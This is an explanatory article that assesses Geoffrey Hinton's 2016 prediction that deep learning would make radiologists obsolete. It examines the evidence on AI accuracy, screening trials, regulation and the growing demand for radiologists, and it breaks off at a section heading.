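# Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction about radiologists and its use as a warning about AI forecasts

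## What Hinton said in 2016 and what it claimed

Geoffrey Hinton, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Toronto, won the Turing Award and a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, the technique behind most of today's AI. In October 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical images, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Both deadlines have now passed. O'Donnell and Jones (2026) point out in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that radiologists are still in demand. Writers on AI and employment often cite the remark as a warning against overconfident forecasts.

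Hinton's remark was about studying images, which is one part of a radiologist's job. Radiologists are physicians who specialise in imaging; technologists run the scanners. Radiologists help choose the examination, study the images (hundreds of them for a CT scan of the body) and write a report for the doctor who ordered them. They also use live images to guide biopsy needles, supervise staff, teach trainees and discuss results with other doctors.

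### The panel and the clip

Hinton made the prediction on 27 October 2016 at "Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence", a one-day conference that the Creative Destruction Lab, a programme for start-up companies, held at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management. It was largely a business event, and the university's *2016 marks important turning point for artificial intelligence* (2016) puts attendance at about 600, including technology executives, investors, journalists and government officials. Hinton, who divided his time between the university and Google, sat on a panel with Yoshua Bengio, Richard Sutton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov, three other prominent machine-learning researchers. The moderator, the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson, asked each panellist where the field would make progress over the next five years.

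According to an attendee's account, Synced's *Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Richard Sutton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov Panel Summary* (2016), Hinton opened with a joke he often made about telling students not to become radiologists because the jobs would be gone in five years. A question from Steve Jurvetson may have influenced the five-year figure. Few people seem to have treated the remark as the main news of the day. The university's report and Jurvetson's notes from that evening, *Deep Thinkers on Deep Learning*, both leave it out and focus on Hinton's hopes for a better artificial neuron. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that nobody on stage pushed back and that he found the argument compelling.

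The remark became famous later through a short video titled "Geoff Hinton: On Radiology". *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) prints a transcript in which Hinton likens a radiologist to "the coyote that's already over the edge of the cliff" but has not yet looked down, as in the Road Runner cartoons. He calls it "completely obvious" that deep learning will do better than radiologists within five years, because "it's going to get a lot more experience". He then hedges, "It might be 10 years", and adds that "we've got plenty of radiologists already". A longer transcript in MRI Questions' *Is the Singularity Near* also includes his admission that he had said this at a hospital and it "didn't go down too well".

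Later writers have often altered the wording. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, a study that gave an AI system part of the British qualifying examination, ends the quotation at five years and treats the fifth anniversary as the time for a test. *Artificial Intelligence: Is It Armageddon for Breast Radiologists?* changes "completely obvious" to "self-evident" and also leaves out the ten years. Omitting the ten-year hedge moves the forecast's deadline from October 2026 to October 2021.

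Some sources make smaller errors about the date and type of event. Sina's *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊* (2026) misdates the remark to November 2016, and a commenter in *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* accordingly set the final deadline at November 2026. MRI Questions calls the panel a public lecture.

Even if Hinton was joking, he was willing to see the line in print, since he gave much the same one to the New Yorker, which published it in April 2017. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, quoted the magazine's version to colleagues that November. Stanford AIMI's *RSNA 2017* (2017) reproduces that version, in which Hinton refers to Wile E. Coyote by name and keeps the five-year timeframe and the words "completely obvious". MRI Questions adds that within months of the panel Hinton learned how much radiologists do besides interpretation, and changed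 his view substantially.

### Why the claim looked plausible

Software that reads scans already existed in 2016 and had a poor record. In the 1990s developers built computer-aided detection programs for mammography, the X-ray examination of the breast. They chose by hand the features to measure, such as the shape and margin of a lump. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the software in 1998, and clinics widely adopted it. *Deep learning in breast imaging* recounts that larger studies then found it raised many false alarms without improving accuracy.

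Deep learning does without the hand-picked features. A deep network is a series of simple calculations in layers. It takes in the brightness values of an image's pixels and produces a number, such as the probability that a lung contains a tumour. The calculations depend on millions of adjustable coefficients, called weights. To train the network, developers start with images that doctors have already labelled. The program computes an answer for each image, compares it with the label, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. As *Artificial Intelligence and Big Data in Public Health* describes, it goes through the collection repeatedly until performance stops improving. Developers then test the network on images that were not used in training.

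The method's breakthrough came in 2012, when Hinton's Toronto team entered a deep network in the ImageNet challenge, an annual contest in recognising what photographs show. *A New Dawn for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* relates that the network cut the error rate dramatically. Within a few years the best programs outscored people on that contest. Late in 2016 Gulshan and colleagues reported a network that looked for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. It caught 87 per cent of diseased cases (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 98 per cent of healthy ones (its specificity). *Artificial Intelligence and Big Data in Public Health* rates that above human specialists, but the task was one narrow diagnostic problem in one kind of picture.

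To illustrate Hinton's point about experience, suppose a radiologist reads fifty scans a day, 220 days a year, for thirty years. That makes 330,000 scans in a career. A network can train on far more, provided somebody has collected and labelled them.

### Four claims in one remark

Gans divides the remark into a prediction (AI will do the diagnostic task without human help) and a prescription (stop training radiologists). Dividing it into four parts makes it easier to score. The capability claim is that deep learning will interpret medical images better than radiologists do. The timing claim is that this will happen within five years, or perhaps ten. The job-loss inference is that radiologists will not be needed because software will read scans better. The training advice is to stop training them at once. In the table, a benchmark is a fixed set of cases with known answers that researchers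 use to score software and doctors.

| Part | What Hinton said | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability claim | Deep learning will "do better than radiologists" | Software interprets the normal range of scans more accurately than radiologists, in hospitals as well as on benchmarks | Software wins only on selected findings, or only on benchmarks |
| Timing claim | Five years; "might be 10" | It happens by October 2021, or at the latest by October 2026 | It happens later or never |
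| Job-loss inference | The coyote has no ground underneath him | Software reads better, and hospitals therefore need far fewer radiologists | Software reads better, and hospitals need as many radiologists as before |
| Training advice | Stop training radiologists "now" | New trainees of 2016 qualify and find little work | They qualify and find plenty |

"Do better than radiologists" could also mean better at the whole job. The forum commenter who set the November deadline took it to mean that radiologists would be completely replaceable, regulation aside. The narrower reading, that the network would be better at interpreting images, fits Hinton's reason better, since the network gets more experience with images. But his comparison of radiologists to a coyote already over the cliff edge and his advice to stop training them make little sense unless he also expected the jobs to disappear.

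Critics tend to overlook that the job-loss inference is conditional. Busy radiologists in 2026 refute it only if software already reads scans better than they do. Otherwise, the capability claim did not come true by its deadline, and the inference remains untested. The training advice looks wrong in both cases.

Written out in full, the argument needs these steps:

1. Interpreting a scan is a prediction problem: pixels go in and a finding comes out.
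2. Deep learning will probably beat existing techniques at any prediction problem with plenty of data. Hinton stated this as a general rule on the same occasion.
3. Enough labelled scans exist, or soon will, for everything that a radiologist looks for. Hinton left this unstated.
4. Deep learning will therefore read scans better than radiologists within five or ten years.
5. Reading scans is nearly all that hospitals need radiologists for. Hinton left this unstated.
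6. Regulators, insurers and hospitals will let software read without a radiologist. Hinton left this unstated.
7. Faster and cheaper reading will not bring in so many more scans that the remaining human work grows. Hinton left this unstated too.
8. Hospitals will therefore soon need few radiologists, and the existing ones will suffice until then, so nobody should train more.

Reading scans is one task in a radiologist's job, which is the bundle of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found 29 tasks listed for radiologists in O*NET, an occupational database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. Image-recognition software directly affects two of them, both of which consist of interpreting images. This count somewhat understates how much of the work is reading scans, because one task can fill much of a working day.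 Agrawal and colleagues accept that automating interpretation could cut demand for radiologists if interpretation takes up a large part of their time.

A small formula shows how the unstated steps combine. Let S be the number of scans a year, t the hours that a radiologist spends reading each one, W the hours of all other work, and H the hours that one radiologist works in a year. The number of radiologists needed is then

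N = (S × t + W) / H.

Software that halves t lowers N by less than half, because W stays the same. If S also doubles, N does not fall at all. Economists call the loss of work to machines a displacement effect, and the extra demand for labour that comes from cheaper and more efficient operations a productivity effect. *Artificial intelligence, machine learning and health systems* applied both concepts to radiology in 2018. Hinton's inference includes only the displacement effect.

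Permission affects the reading time, t. Assistive software needs a physician to read the scan and sign the report, so it can reduce t but not to zero. Only autonomous software, which works without that physician, can eliminate it. Hinton later addressed one obstacle to acceptance, the complaint that a network cannot explain its conclusions. In the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, he writes a "2" on a piece of paper and asks what makes it a two. People cannot really say, and he thinks radiologists have the same difficulty explaining how they read scans.

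The advice to stop training radiologists was risky because training takes so long. A doctor who wrote about the prediction in The New Republic was in the third year of college when Hinton made it, and in 2024 was still in the second year of residency, the hospital training that follows medical school. Hinton presumably meant "plenty of radiologists already" to cover the possibility that his prediction would take ten years to come true. If careers last thirty years, ages are evenly spread, and trainees already in the system kept qualifying until 2021, stopping new training in 2016 would have left the profession about a sixth smaller by October 2026. A country that then resumed training would have waited years for replacements.

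### Who agreed and who objected

Four weeks before the panel, the physicians Obermeyer and Emanuel (2016) similarly predicted, in *Predicting the Future* in the New England Journal of Medicine, that machine learning would displace much of the work of radiologists within "years, not decades". They argued that radiologists mostly interpret digital images, which developers can feed straight to an algorithm, and that an algorithm works as well at 2 a.m. as at 9 a.m. They were more careful than Hinton about the data, warning that algorithms may need millions of observations and can pick up accidental patterns, so developers must test them on patients from other places or periods.

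Ezekiel Emanuel was less careful the following year, when he said that radiologists were "definitely out of a job in the next decade", as quoted in Chief Healthcare Executive's *Evolution, Not Extinction*. Barack Obama had already spoken in 2016 as if the job losses were under way. An American College of Radiology author replied in HealthManagement's *Do AI and machine learning herald the end of radiology?* (2018) that they were not, and complained that some people were talking medical students out of the specialty.

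The profession responded quickly. On 27 November 2016, a month after the panel, Keith Dreyer of Massachusetts General Hospital lectured on thinking machines at the annual congress of the Radiological Society of North America. He thought that machine intelligence might surpass that of all humans combined by about 2029, according to RSNA's *Evolution of Machine Learning Will Strengthen Radiology* (2016). But he expected radiologists to become "centaur diagnosticians", after Garry Kasparov's name for playing chess with a computer's help. Dreyer thus accepted most of the claim about what AI would be able to do, but rejected the inference that radiologists would lose their jobs. His analogy holds only as long as the human adds something, which is hard to reconcile with a forecast of superhuman machines by 2029.

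In JAMA that December, Saurabh Jha and Eric Topol proposed merging radiologists and pathologists into "information specialists", who would interpret the important data, advise on further tests and guide other doctors. HealthManagement's *Radiologists and Pathologists as 'Information Specialists'* (2016) summarises the plan. The survey *Deep learning in radiology* (2018) judged that results were far from showing that algorithms could replace a radiologist across all diagnostic work, though it expected this to change in the coming years. In response to the training advice, *Artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2018) argued that radiology schools should not close, because earlier inventions such as ultrasound and MRI had strengthened the radiologist's role.

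The most careful reply came from the conference's own hosts. Ajay Agrawal had founded the Creative Destruction Lab, and in *Prediction Machines* (2018) he, Gans and Avi Goldfarb gave Hinton's remark a section to itself. Gans has since quoted its conclusion, which lists five roles that would remain for people in the short and medium term:

- choosing which image to take
- using live images during medical procedures
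- interpreting what the software reports
- training software on new imaging technologies
- overruling the software, perhaps on the strength of information that it lacks

Gans now looks back on this passage with some satisfaction, and it did identify the weak step in Hinton's argument. But the book left open whether radiologists, other specialists or some new combined profession would fill the five roles, so it did not forecast that radiologists would thrive. A year later, Agrawal and colleagues still thought it was unclear whether the number of radiologists would rise or fall.

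## Whether deep learning now reads scans better than radiologists

Deep learning now outperforms radiologists on some findings in some kinds of scan, but nobody has yet shown that it does so for everything a radiologist reads. The best evidence that it helps patients comes from breast screening, where radiologists kept reading the images alongside the software. The evidence was much weaker in October 2021, Hinton's earlier deadline.

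### What "better" can mean

A program can beat radiologists on a benchmark for one finding, such as pneumonia on a chest X-ray. Beating them across the normal range of scans, where the reader has to notice and identify whatever is there, is much harder. Neither result guarantees better outcomes for patients, such as fewer missed cancers or fewer needless biopsies.

Most studies score readers by sensitivity (the share of diseased patients they flag) and specificity (the share of healthy patients they clear). A high score on one means little without the other, and even a reader that scores well on both can raise more false alarms than it finds cancers when the disease is rare. If 10 women in 1,000 have breast cancer and a program reaches 90 per cent on both measures, it finds 9 of the 10 cancers but also wrongly flags 99 of the 990 healthy women.

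Most programs give each scan a score and count it as suspicious if the score is above a chosen cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more disease but also raises more false alarms. To compare programs without choosing a cut-off, researchers use the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased scan scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

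### The record by October 2021

Within about a year of Hinton's remark, a deep network called CheXNet detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of board-certified radiologists on a benchmark, as Mousa recounts in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Its developers had trained it on more than 100,000 chest X-rays. Released in 2017, it was free and could classify a new X-ray in under a second on one consumer graphics card. Companies such as Lunit and Aidoc have since released models that detect hundreds of diseases and beat radiologists on benchmarks.

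Most of these models perform one task on one type of image, such as detecting lung nodules on a chest CT. A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work, and would get separate results instead of a description of the scan. According to Mousa, about 60 per cent of the models are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of American imaging.

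Broader systems came after the deadline. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026), from Harrison.ai, a company that builds such systems, gives a brief history. It dates expert-level detection without hand-labelled images to 2022, with CheXzero, which handled only chest X-rays. No system in that history from October 2021 or earlier could have handled the full range of a radiologist's work.

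### Specialised software against radiologists

Narrow tools still do not reliably outperform radiologists, even at the tasks they were built for. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, collects tests of software reading alone. In one emergency department, a fracture detector caught 87.5 per cent of fractures and an expert radiologist caught 77.1 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. In another study, which used CT to determine which X-rays showed a fracture, the radiologist had higher sensitivity than the software (92 to 82 per cent) and higher specificity (88 to 69 per cent). Software did badly just outside its main task, catching 60 per cent of dislocations and 25 per cent of joint effusions (fluid build-ups in a joint).

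The answer depends largely on which doctors the software is compared with. On chest X-rays, one program was more sensitive than emergency physicians (64.4 to 49.2 per cent) but much less sensitive than an expert radiologist (83.9 per cent). The review also describes an algorithm that clearly outperformed radiologists, catching 95.0 per cent of critical findings to their 84.4 per cent, though in a simulated reading session.

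Lung nodules are among the oldest targets for this kind of software. *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists* compares two commercial systems with two radiologists on chest CTs from 102 patients, who had a total of 353 nodules or masses. The radiologists found 90 to 94 per cent of them, and the software found 80 to 89 per cent. The software also produced more false alarms, with 5 to 8 per scan compared with 2 to 4 for the radiologists. Two radiologists are a small sample, but the scans came from routine hospital care.

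### The general models of 2026

Alibaba's DAMO Academy and a hospital of Zhejiang University published DAMO RADAR, the strongest challenger to radiologists, in Science on 18 September 2026, less than six weeks before Hinton's ten years ran out. It checks CT scans of the abdomen, taken after an injection of contrast dye, for 146 conditions in 18 organs. RADAR learned from about 400,000 examinations and the reports radiologists had already written about them, so doctors did not have to outline each diseased area by hand. It locates each organ, then links that part of the scan to the matching part of the report.

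The Chinese news report *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (澎湃新闻, 2026) describes a test of the AI system RADAR against 26 radiologists, 11 senior and 15 junior, from 14 institutions, using scans of 300 patients. RADAR's average performance beat all 15 juniors and eight of the seniors. The other three seniors did slightly better than RADAR. Across nearly 40,000 routine examinations, its average AUC was 0.913. *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (新智元, 2026) gives similar average AUCs of about 0.895 at eight outside centres and 0.904 on 27,267 emergency scans.

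This is the best evidence for Hinton so far, but it covers only one region of the body and one kind of scan. In practice, radiologists can also use the patient's complaint, history and laboratory results. The evaluation also treated each condition as a separate yes-or-no decision, whereas a radiologist often has to choose between several diseases that could explain the same shadow.

Yamagishi, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Generalist CT Foundation Models Differentiate Liver Tumors?*, tested that choice in November. They ran RADAR on scans from a Beijing hospital of 517 patients with one of four types of liver tumour, and took the type with the highest score as its answer. RADAR was right in 54.4 per cent of cases, compared with the 42 per cent it would have got by always answering "metastasis". It labelled 129 of the 421 cancers as hemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels,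 which is a mistake that can delay treatment.

The team then left the network unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its internal features, using scans from four moments before and after the dye injection. Accuracy rose to 79.9 per cent, and the classifier mistook only five cancers for hemangioma. RADAR had therefore learned much of what it needed, but its standard outputs did not reflect this. Its developers did not design those scores for ranking diseases against one another, so 54.4 per cent understates what the network has learned. A hospital that installed the released version would still get the standard outputs, without the added classifier. No radiologists read these scans, so the study cannot show whether they or RADAR are better at telling liver tumours apart.

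Merlin, a similar model for abdominal CT, did worse in the same study. NIH's *Automated CT scan analysis could fast-track clinical assessments* describes Merlin's main evaluation, which used more than 50,000 unseen scans. The evaluation measured how closely the software matched human conclusions, so it could show software equaling radiologists but not surpassing them.

Other general models draft the whole report. Harrison.Rad 1.5 does so for X-rays, including mammograms, and takes account of earlier images and the patient's history. Mall and colleagues say it was the only system they evaluated that passed a simulated part of the British qualifying examination for radiologists. In a 2025 evaluation by the American College of Radiology and the hospital group Mass General Brigham, however, 113 participants assessed reports on 117 cases. They found the previous version's drafts clinically acceptable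 in 65.4 per cent of evaluations, compared with 79.6 per cent for radiologists' reports. No regulator has cleared either version for clinical use.

*Astra* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that drafts CT reports. According to the model's release page, *weight for Astra*, junior and mid-level radiologists at outside hospitals drafted chest reports 29.6 per cent faster with its help, and their abdominal reports were 11.3 per cent more complete. Because these figures compare radiologists who had the drafts with radiologists who did not, they are good evidence that Astra is useful but do not show that it reads scans better than the radiologists using it.

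### Why benchmark wins did not carry over

Programs often lose accuracy when a new hospital uses them. Mousa puts the drop at up to 20 percentage points. Sometimes the network has overfitted, learning peculiarities of its training images that do not hold elsewhere. Hospitals also use different scanners and record their data differently. Developers do not always check for this loss of accuracy. Among 2024 models whose makers disclosed the number of test sites, 38 per cent had test data from a single hospital.

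Training images also tend to be easy. Developers usually keep a scan only if experts agree on the diagnosis and the picture is sharp, which excludes many of the cases doctors find hard. In a 2022 study, a pneumonia detector did worse when the disease was mild or when another lung condition resembled it. One radiologist told Mousa about a program that labels surgical staples as bleeding because of the bright streaks they leave on the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports that models that answer questions in words can sometimes get the answer without looking at the X-ray, so a correct answer does not always show that they can read one.

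Benchmarks can also understate radiologists' accuracy. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a mammography program that outperformed 61 per cent of 101 radiologists across nine test collections. It also cites a review of 16 studies in which software beat people in staged reading tests, with an AUC of 0.87 against 0.81. When researchers compared software with radiologists' readings from real screening, the two were about equal. Perhaps people read less carefully when no patient is waiting for the result. Mousa mentions a study of 27 mammogram readers whose accuracy on a test set had essentially no correlation with their accuracy on real patients.

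A doctor using assistive software should in principle do better than either one alone, since they miss different things, but the doctor may start to defer to the software. A 2011 review found that clinicians who received wrong guidance from a system were 26 per cent more likely to make a wrong decision than colleagues working without the system. Experience protects only partly against this. Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology* describes a study in which incorrect AI predictions sharply reduced the accuracy of even experienced mammogram readers. Xiao Wenbo, who heads radiology at the hospital that helped develop RADAR, told 新智元 that junior doctors write near-senior reports with the software and fall back to junior level without it. Xiao wants doctors to read each scan before consulting the software.

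### Computer-aided mammography, 1998 to 2018

Something similar had already happened in breast screening with older detection programs, which relied on hand-picked features. Early trials suggested that radiologists read mammograms more accurately with the programs' prompts. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, began paying for their use in 2001. Radiologists earned $7 more for each screening mammogram they read with the programs. By 2010 they were using them on about 74 per cent of the country's mammograms.

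The software performed poorly in ordinary clinics. Mousa recounts a study of 430,000 mammograms from 200,000 women, taken at 43 clinics between 1998 and 2002. At the seven clinics that adopted the software, doctors performed 20 per cent more biopsies but found no more cancer. In pooled studies, using the software led doctors to call back 10 per cent more women without increasing detection, while having a second person read the scans increased detection and slightly reduced callbacks.

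A 2004 experiment suggests why. Twenty breast-screening specialists read mammograms with the software's prompts on, and another group read the same films without them. The specialists with prompts found barely half of the cancers, compared with 68 per cent for the other group. The gap was widest for cancers the software missed, because many doctors seem to have taken the absence of a prompt as a sign that there was no cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

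These programs did not use deep learning, so their failure is weak evidence about the accuracy of modern networks. It is much stronger evidence against trusting early reader studies, because the software succeeded in its trials and was adopted across most of the country, yet found no additional cancers.

### The Swedish screening trial

Deep learning has done far better at the same job. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups for mammography screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination. In the other group, software sent about 90 per cent of examinations to one radiologist and the rest to two, and helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

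Radiologists using the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, which reviews the trial, also reports that false alarms did not rise significantly and that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.2 per cent.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the main result in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They compared rates of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent, and they did, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to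 1.18. That interval also includes 1, so the apparent 12 per cent fall, or roughly eleven fewer women with interval cancers in a group of about 53,000, may be due to chance.

Specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups, while sensitivity rose from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent. The published rates show where the rise came from. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

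with software: 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5 per cent

without: 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) ≈ 74 per cent

Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have been found before the next screening. Some of those women will have benefited from earlier treatment, while others may have had tumours that would never have harmed them. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* tentatively favours a real benefit, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The trial's main outcome was interval cancers rather than deaths.

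Non-randomised studies of programmes elsewhere have found similar results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes a German study of 463,094 women in which screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, at a similar recall rate.

A radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial did not compare software alone with radiologists, as a test of Hinton's claim would require. Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that software alone found 0.98 times as many cancers in that trial as the standard pair of radiologists, with a confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.04. The software therefore tied with two radiologists, but the trial covered only one task.

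### How many tools there are and how much they read

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries when it was updated on 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). About three-quarters of them are radiology devices. Of all the entries, 475 were authorised before the end of 2021.

The count measures how many products companies may sell. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 96.2 per cent of authorisations up to 2025 went through a route called 510(k). This route requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but not that it reads scans better than a radiologist or that patients do better. IntuitionLabs cites a review of 691 cleared devices in which 1.6 per cent had data from a randomised trial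 and fewer than 1 per cent reported patient outcomes. The total also counts updated versions of a product separately, and the radiology entries include software for planning radiation treatment, which does not diagnose anything.

Regulators have barely begun to address software that writes radiology reports. In October 2026, the FDA was still collecting comments on how to evaluate generative AI devices. One proposal in its discussion paper is a competency assessment loosely based on physician training.

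The list also doesn't record how often anyone uses a tool. A stroke detector may run only on head scans of patients with a suspected stroke, and a radiologist still reads those scans, partly for legal and insurance reasons. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48 per cent of radiologists used AI at all. In *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, Seth, a neuroradiologist and an executive at Rad AI, which sells AI software for radiology, gives "roughly half" for the United States. Neither figure measures the share of scans on which the software is used. In a 2025 survey, only 19 per cent of respondents who had started piloting or deploying AI in radiology reported a high degree of success.

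### The verdict at each deadline

| Meaning of "better" | October 2021 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On a benchmark for one finding | Yes, for some findings, starting with pneumonia in 2017 | Yes, for many findings, though radiologists still win on others |
| Across everything a radiologist reads | No | Not shown; RADAR beat most radiologists in a test on abdominal CT |
| In patients' outcomes | No; the older mammography software had failed, and MASAI had only begun | Not shown for software alone; in breast screening, radiologists with software found more cancers without a significant rise in false alarms |

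Smithsonian magazine credits Hinton with correctly foreseeing a machine colleague that "matches or exceeds" the performance of physicians. That is true for selected tasks, but Hinton spoke of radiologists in general. On that broader reading, the capability claim had failed at five years and remained unproven at ten, though it was much closer to being right by then. In 2021 no program was a serious candidate, but by the autumn of 2026 one could outperform most of the radiologists it was compared with across 146 abdominal conditions.

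## Why demand for radiologists rose

The United States has more radiologists than it had in 2016 and pays them more, but it still has too few. Software does not yet outperform radiologists at reading most scans, so Hinton's inference about job losses has to be judged by why demand held up and whether the same reasons would apply if the software improved.

### The workforce figures

Published headcounts of radiologists differ. A Yale team counted 34,328 practising radiologists in 2010 and 38,306 in 2022, a rise of 12 per cent, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. Because the population also grew, the number per 100,000 people rose only from 11.1 to 11.5. The Neiman Health Policy Institute, which counts radiologists enrolled to treat Medicare patients, found 30,723 in 2014 and 36,024 in 2023, a rise of 17.3 per cent (Imaging Technology News,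 2024). *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055* (Christensen, Parikh and colleagues, 2025) also uses Medicare records but gives 37,482 for 2023. The economist Christoph Herpfer puts growth over the past ten years at about 10 per cent (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*).

Training has also expanded. In March 2026 American programmes offered 1,478 residency places in diagnostic and interventional radiology, 5 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026). RT Medical's *U.S. Radiology Training Programs Offer More Positions Than Ever* (2026) lists 1,241 of them as diagnostic, up from 1,210.

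Employers want more radiologists than they can hire. The recruiting platform RadBoard.io found 7,469 active job postings in May 2026, and 1,470 of them had been open for more than 60 days. In a survey published in January 2025, 67 per cent of radiologists said their practices were understaffed (AuntMinnie, *ACR/RBMA workforce survey*).

Radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 per cent in a year, according to a Medscape study that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites. Mousa puts the 2025 average at $520,000 and says this was over 48 per cent more than in 2015. US consumer prices rose by about a third over that decade, so the real increase was roughly a tenth.

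Britain is short of radiologists too. According to Mall and colleagues, the Royal College of Radiologists reported in 2025 that the country had 32 per cent fewer consultant radiologists than it needed, a gap of nearly 2,300. Demand for imaging grew by 8 per cent in 2024, while the workforce grew by 4.7 per cent. The college expects the shortfall to reach 40 per cent by 2030 if this continues. It measures the shortfall against its own estimate of need, not by counting vacant posts.

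The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota is the usual example of a hospital that adopted AI and kept hiring radiologists. It had about 260 radiologists in 2016 and more than 400 in 2025, when its radiology department was using more than 250 AI models. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, some of these models flag possible blood clots or tumours, and one measures the volume of a kidney, a task staff used to do by hand. Mayo's radiology staff grew about 55 per cent, several times the national rate, so the clinic is not typical. Its experience shows that a hospital can use AI heavily and still hire radiologists, but not that AI caused the hiring.

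### How much of the job is reading

In the best-known time study, an observer followed 14 radiologists at three hospitals in the Vancouver area for about 154 hours in October and November 2012. *Radiologists spend only a third of their time reading images* (Yee, 2013) reports that they spent 36.4 per cent of their time interpreting images, 12.7 per cent deciding how to carry out scans that other doctors had requested, and 7.1 per cent on personal time. The remaining 43.8 per cent went to work such as supervising scans, teaching, consulting other doctors and caring for patients. Image-guided procedures alone accounted for 10.9 per cent, according to Health Imaging's *Noninterpretative duties gobble more than half of the work day*. Other staff interrupted the radiologists six times an hour on average, often about matters that somebody reading off-site could not have handled.

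If software had taken over all the reading, these radiologists would still have had most of a day's work. But the sample was small and covered only day shifts in hospitals. It also excluded interventional radiologists, who treat patients using live images and read less than their colleagues. Other radiologists read far more. Jeff Chang, who co-founded the software company Rad AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he read 150 to 200 studies per night shift as an emergency radiologist. A commenter on Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work remotely and rarely deal with patients.

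Interventional work has also become concentrated among fewer radiologists. Half of American radiologists did none in 2023, up from a third in 2008, according to Imaging Technology News' *Interventional Radiology Continues to be Increasingly Concentrated Among Fewer Radiologists* (2026). The 36 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to the profession as a whole.

### Faster reading and more scans

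Demand is elastic when it rises strongly as a service becomes cheaper or faster. Demand for imaging seems to have been elastic in the early 2000s, when hospitals replaced film with digital images. Mousa cites a study at Vancouver General Hospital, where radiologists' productivity rose by 27 per cent for plain X-rays and 98 per cent for CT within a year of the switch. No radiologists lost their jobs. Between 2000 and 2008, the use of imaging per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60 per cent, mainly because doctors ordered more per visit.

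The main reduction was in waiting time. Before the switch, the median time to an X-ray report was 76 hours for emergency patients who went home and 84 hours for patients admitted to hospital. Afterwards, it was 38 and 35 hours, respectively. Doctors who can get an answer sooner have more reason to ask for a scan. Whole-body CT, once reserved for exceptional injuries, became common.

Along with digital images, better scanners increased the demand for radiologists. *The effects of changes in utilization and technological advancements of cross-sectional imaging* reports that CT and MRI examinations at one institution rose from 84,409 in 1999 to 147,336 in 2010. Each examination also produced many more images, so the average radiologist had to interpret 16.1 images a minute, up from 2.9. Workloads had been rising before that. Figures in AuntMinnie's *Rad workload shows double-digit increase*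 imply that procedures per full-time radiologist rose from about 11,100 in 1992 to 13,900 in 2003.

The film story fits the past decade less well. Caseloads grew by 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025, and Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes some of the demand to AI tools that made imaging cheaper and faster. Waits should have become shorter if faster results were driving demand, but the time taken to report a scan more than doubled over a decade, according to Neiman Institute research covered by Radiology Business (2026), probably because the workforce was already at capacity. Doctors kept ordering scans even as reports took longer. Elastic demand is a good reason to expect more scans if AI greatly speeds up reading, but it explains little of the growth so far.

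### Ageing patients and departing radiologists

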